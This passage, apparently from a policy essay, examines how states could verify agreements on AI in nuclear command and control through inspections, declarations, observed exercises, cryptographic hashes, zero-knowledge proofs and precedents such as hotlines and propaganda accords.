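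Inspectors also know roughly how much nuclear material a bomb requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, so it can look for missing amounts of about that size. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Ankit Panda explains that this approach does not carry over to AI. A dangerous amount of computing power is much harder to define, because data, training methods and design also matter. Private companies, not governments, also make and sell most of the computing equipment.

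Counting chips would be even less useful for nuclear decision support than for AI in general. Developers may need a huge data centre to train a large model, but a military could then run a copy on a few machines. Older rule-based software, like the kind that could run an automatic launch system, needs almost no computing power.

Software is also easy to change. A state hiding 50 missiles from inspectors would need trucks to move them and somewhere to put them, but an officer could replace a forbidden program in minutes and restore it after the inspectors left.

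Suppose a state declares 40 computers in its warning system, and one of them runs a forbidden program. Inspectors who examine 14 of them at random have a 35% chance of finding it, just above the one-in-three chance needed to deter cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example. If the state has an even chance of deleting the program in time, the inspectors must examine 27 computers to stay above that threshold. If the program runs on a forty-first computer that the state never declared, they will not find it even if they examine all 40.

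Secrecy also makes software harder to inspect than warheads. Under New START, inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build one. To learn what a warning program does, inspectors might have to read its code or test it on many examples, and either would help them find inputs that fool it. A government could reasonably conclude that such an inspection weakened its deterrent. Lin's doubts about verification are therefore well founded for any agreement that depends on inspecting software.

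### What other evidence could reveal

Governments could instead look at how people use the software. The easiest evidence to get is published doctrine. Su and colleagues propose national declarations that set out each state's plans for AI in its nuclear forces, possibly with the backing of the UN Security Council. Rivals would learn what the state considered acceptable and could compare the declaration with its budgets, contracts and training manuals. A declaration would not reveal a secret order that contradicted it, but the risk of exposure would grow with the number of officers who had to follow that order.

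**Testing standards.** States could exchange information on how they test AI before they rely on it. Perry World House points out that commercial testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends bringing more technical experts into unofficial US-China talks. It suggests that US national laboratories, including a centre at Sandia that specialises in cooperative monitoring, help run the talks.

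Such exchanges would show whether a rival understood problems such as automation bias and measured how often its officers caught errors, but not whether it applied the tests to its real systems. A state could describe an excellent procedure and then skip it under pressure to deploy. The exchanges would still be worthwhile if they helped an honest but inexperienced rival avoid a false alarm.

A government could let foreign officers watch an exercise in which its staff handled a mock attack warning. European states have exchanged observers at large conventional exercises under agreements that began in 1986. Observers of a mock warning could see how many people assessed it, whether those people had a separate display of the sensor readings, and whether anyone could overrule the software.

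Observers would miss anything the host did differently on ordinary days. NATO governments have accused Russia of dividing large exercises into smaller ones on paper to avoid the duty to invite observers. A nuclear state could use ten officers in a carefully staged exercise for observers, then leave only two of them on the night shift. Surprise visits would reveal more, but few governments would allow them in a warning centre.

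States could use demonstrations to answer narrower questions. A state might show visitors that no cable connected its warning software to the equipment that sends launch orders, or feed fake attack data into a copy of the system and let them watch officers reject the resulting warning. This would prove that the safeguard existed and could work, but not that the copy matched the real system or that engineers would not connect the cable later.

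### Technical methods of verification

Cryptography can show that software has not changed while keeping its contents secret. A program called a hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. A state could give its rival the string for an approved program. Inspectors could later use equipment that both sides trusted to calculate the string for the installed copy and check whether the two matched.

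This would detect an unauthorised update, but the rival still would not know whether the original program was safe. It would also be awkward for software that engineers must update often to fix security flaws.

A more ambitious method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove a statement about secret information without revealing the information. A state might prove, for example, that its program never sends a launch command unless it has received codes from two people. Someone would first have to turn "human control" into a precise mathematical rule. The proof would not show whether the two people had read the warning before entering their codes.

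Some computer chips can help connect such a proof to a real machine by signing a statement of which software they are running, a feature known as remote attestation. Each side would have to trust that the chip's manufacturer had not built in a way to forge the statement, and China and the United States would have difficulty agreeing on one.

Designers of nuclear inspections have faced a similar problem of trust. In the 1990s, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work on an "information barrier", a device that would measure a secret warhead component and show only a green or red light. The host had to be sure the device leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure the host had not rigged it. The partners built prototypes but never used them to verify a treaty.

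All of these methods provide evidence about a particular machine, but none can rule out a second machine. Cryptography is therefore more useful for confirming that an agreed safeguard is present than for ruling out a forbidden program. An agreement that required a working manual control would be easier to verify than one that banned AI advice.

Several weak checks might together be good enough. If five independent checks each had a 10% chance of exposing a cheat, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. But the checks might not be independent, because a secret computer in an undeclared building could defeat inspections, demonstrations and cryptography at once. Evidence from spies, defectors and procurement records would be especially valuable because it does not depend on what the state declares.

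### Precedents for social media

No arms control agreement deals specifically with social media, but the hotline is the best existing model for private messages about it. It gives a leader a written, authenticated message, without the public audience that makes a threat hard to withdraw. In its message of September 2001, the United States only named its action, gave the reason and stated that Russia was not the target. A government could follow the same pattern to disown a forged video.

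Governments tried to limit radio propaganda through a 1936 League of Nations convention. Member states promised to stop broadcasts that incited war, and to prevent and correct false statements likely to harm international understanding. Germany, Italy and Japan did not join, so the convention did not bind the governments that most worried its supporters. Britain and France joined but withdrew in the 1980s.

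In the Simla Agreement of 1972, India and Pakistan promised to do everything in their power to prevent hostile propaganda against each other. The promise did not stop the false reports of 2019 and 2025 from spreading. It was too broad to enforce, and neither government controls everything its citizens and broadcasters say.

A more specific precedent is the April 2018 agreement between North and South Korea to stop loudspeaker broadcasts and leaflets along their border. Soldiers could hear whether the other side's loudspeakers were on, so neither side needed inspectors. The broadcasts resumed in 2024 after North Korea sent balloons full of rubbish across the border, and both sides stopped them again in 2025.

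A promise to keep official accounts free of nuclear threats would be as easy to check as the Korean agreement to silence loudspeakers, but that agreement still failed when relations got worse. A promise not to spread forgeries would be harder to check, like the 2015 pledge on cyber theft, which the victims could verify only in part.

### Which measures need verification

Before accepting a limit, a government can ask whether it would regret complying if it later found that its rival had cheated. If it would not, it can accept the limit without verification. If the rival's cheating could leave it defenceless, it needs more than a promise.

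| Measure | Position of an honest state if its rival cheats | Need for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent warning channels and tests with planted errors | It still has a more reliable warning system | None |
| Human approval of every launch | It still avoids automatic launches of its own | Low, unless it fears losing its leaders |
| Hotlines and notices of tests or accidents | It may receive false messages, which it can compare with other evidence | Low |
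| No nuclear threats on official accounts | It sees the violation at once and can respond | Low, because the posts are public |
| No intrusion into a rival's NC3 | It gives up access that its rival keeps | Moderate, and victims may detect some intrusions |
| Slower or simpler decision support | It may respond later than its rival expects to | Low if its weapons can survive an attack, high if they cannot |
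| No use of AI to find submarines or mobile missiles | Its rival may become able to destroy its forces | High |

As with giving up prompt launch, the answers also depend on whether a state's weapons could survive an attack.

Verification can still be useful for measures that do not strictly need it. A state that keeps people in control of its weapons is safer from its own mistakes, but its rival benefits only if it believes that people are in control. Otherwise the rival may prepare for an automatic response that does not exist. Observed exercises and demonstrations could give the rival some reason to believe the claim, though they could not catch a determined cheat.

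The hardest case is a limit on searching for hidden weapons. The sensors and software also have ordinary military uses, inspectors could not easily tell what a navy had learned from them, and a state that cheated successfully might gain a decisive advantage. No existing verification method could make states confident that a rival was keeping a promise not to search for their submarines, so states that want to protect them will probably have to rely on quieter designs, decoys and patrol areas that are hard to reach.
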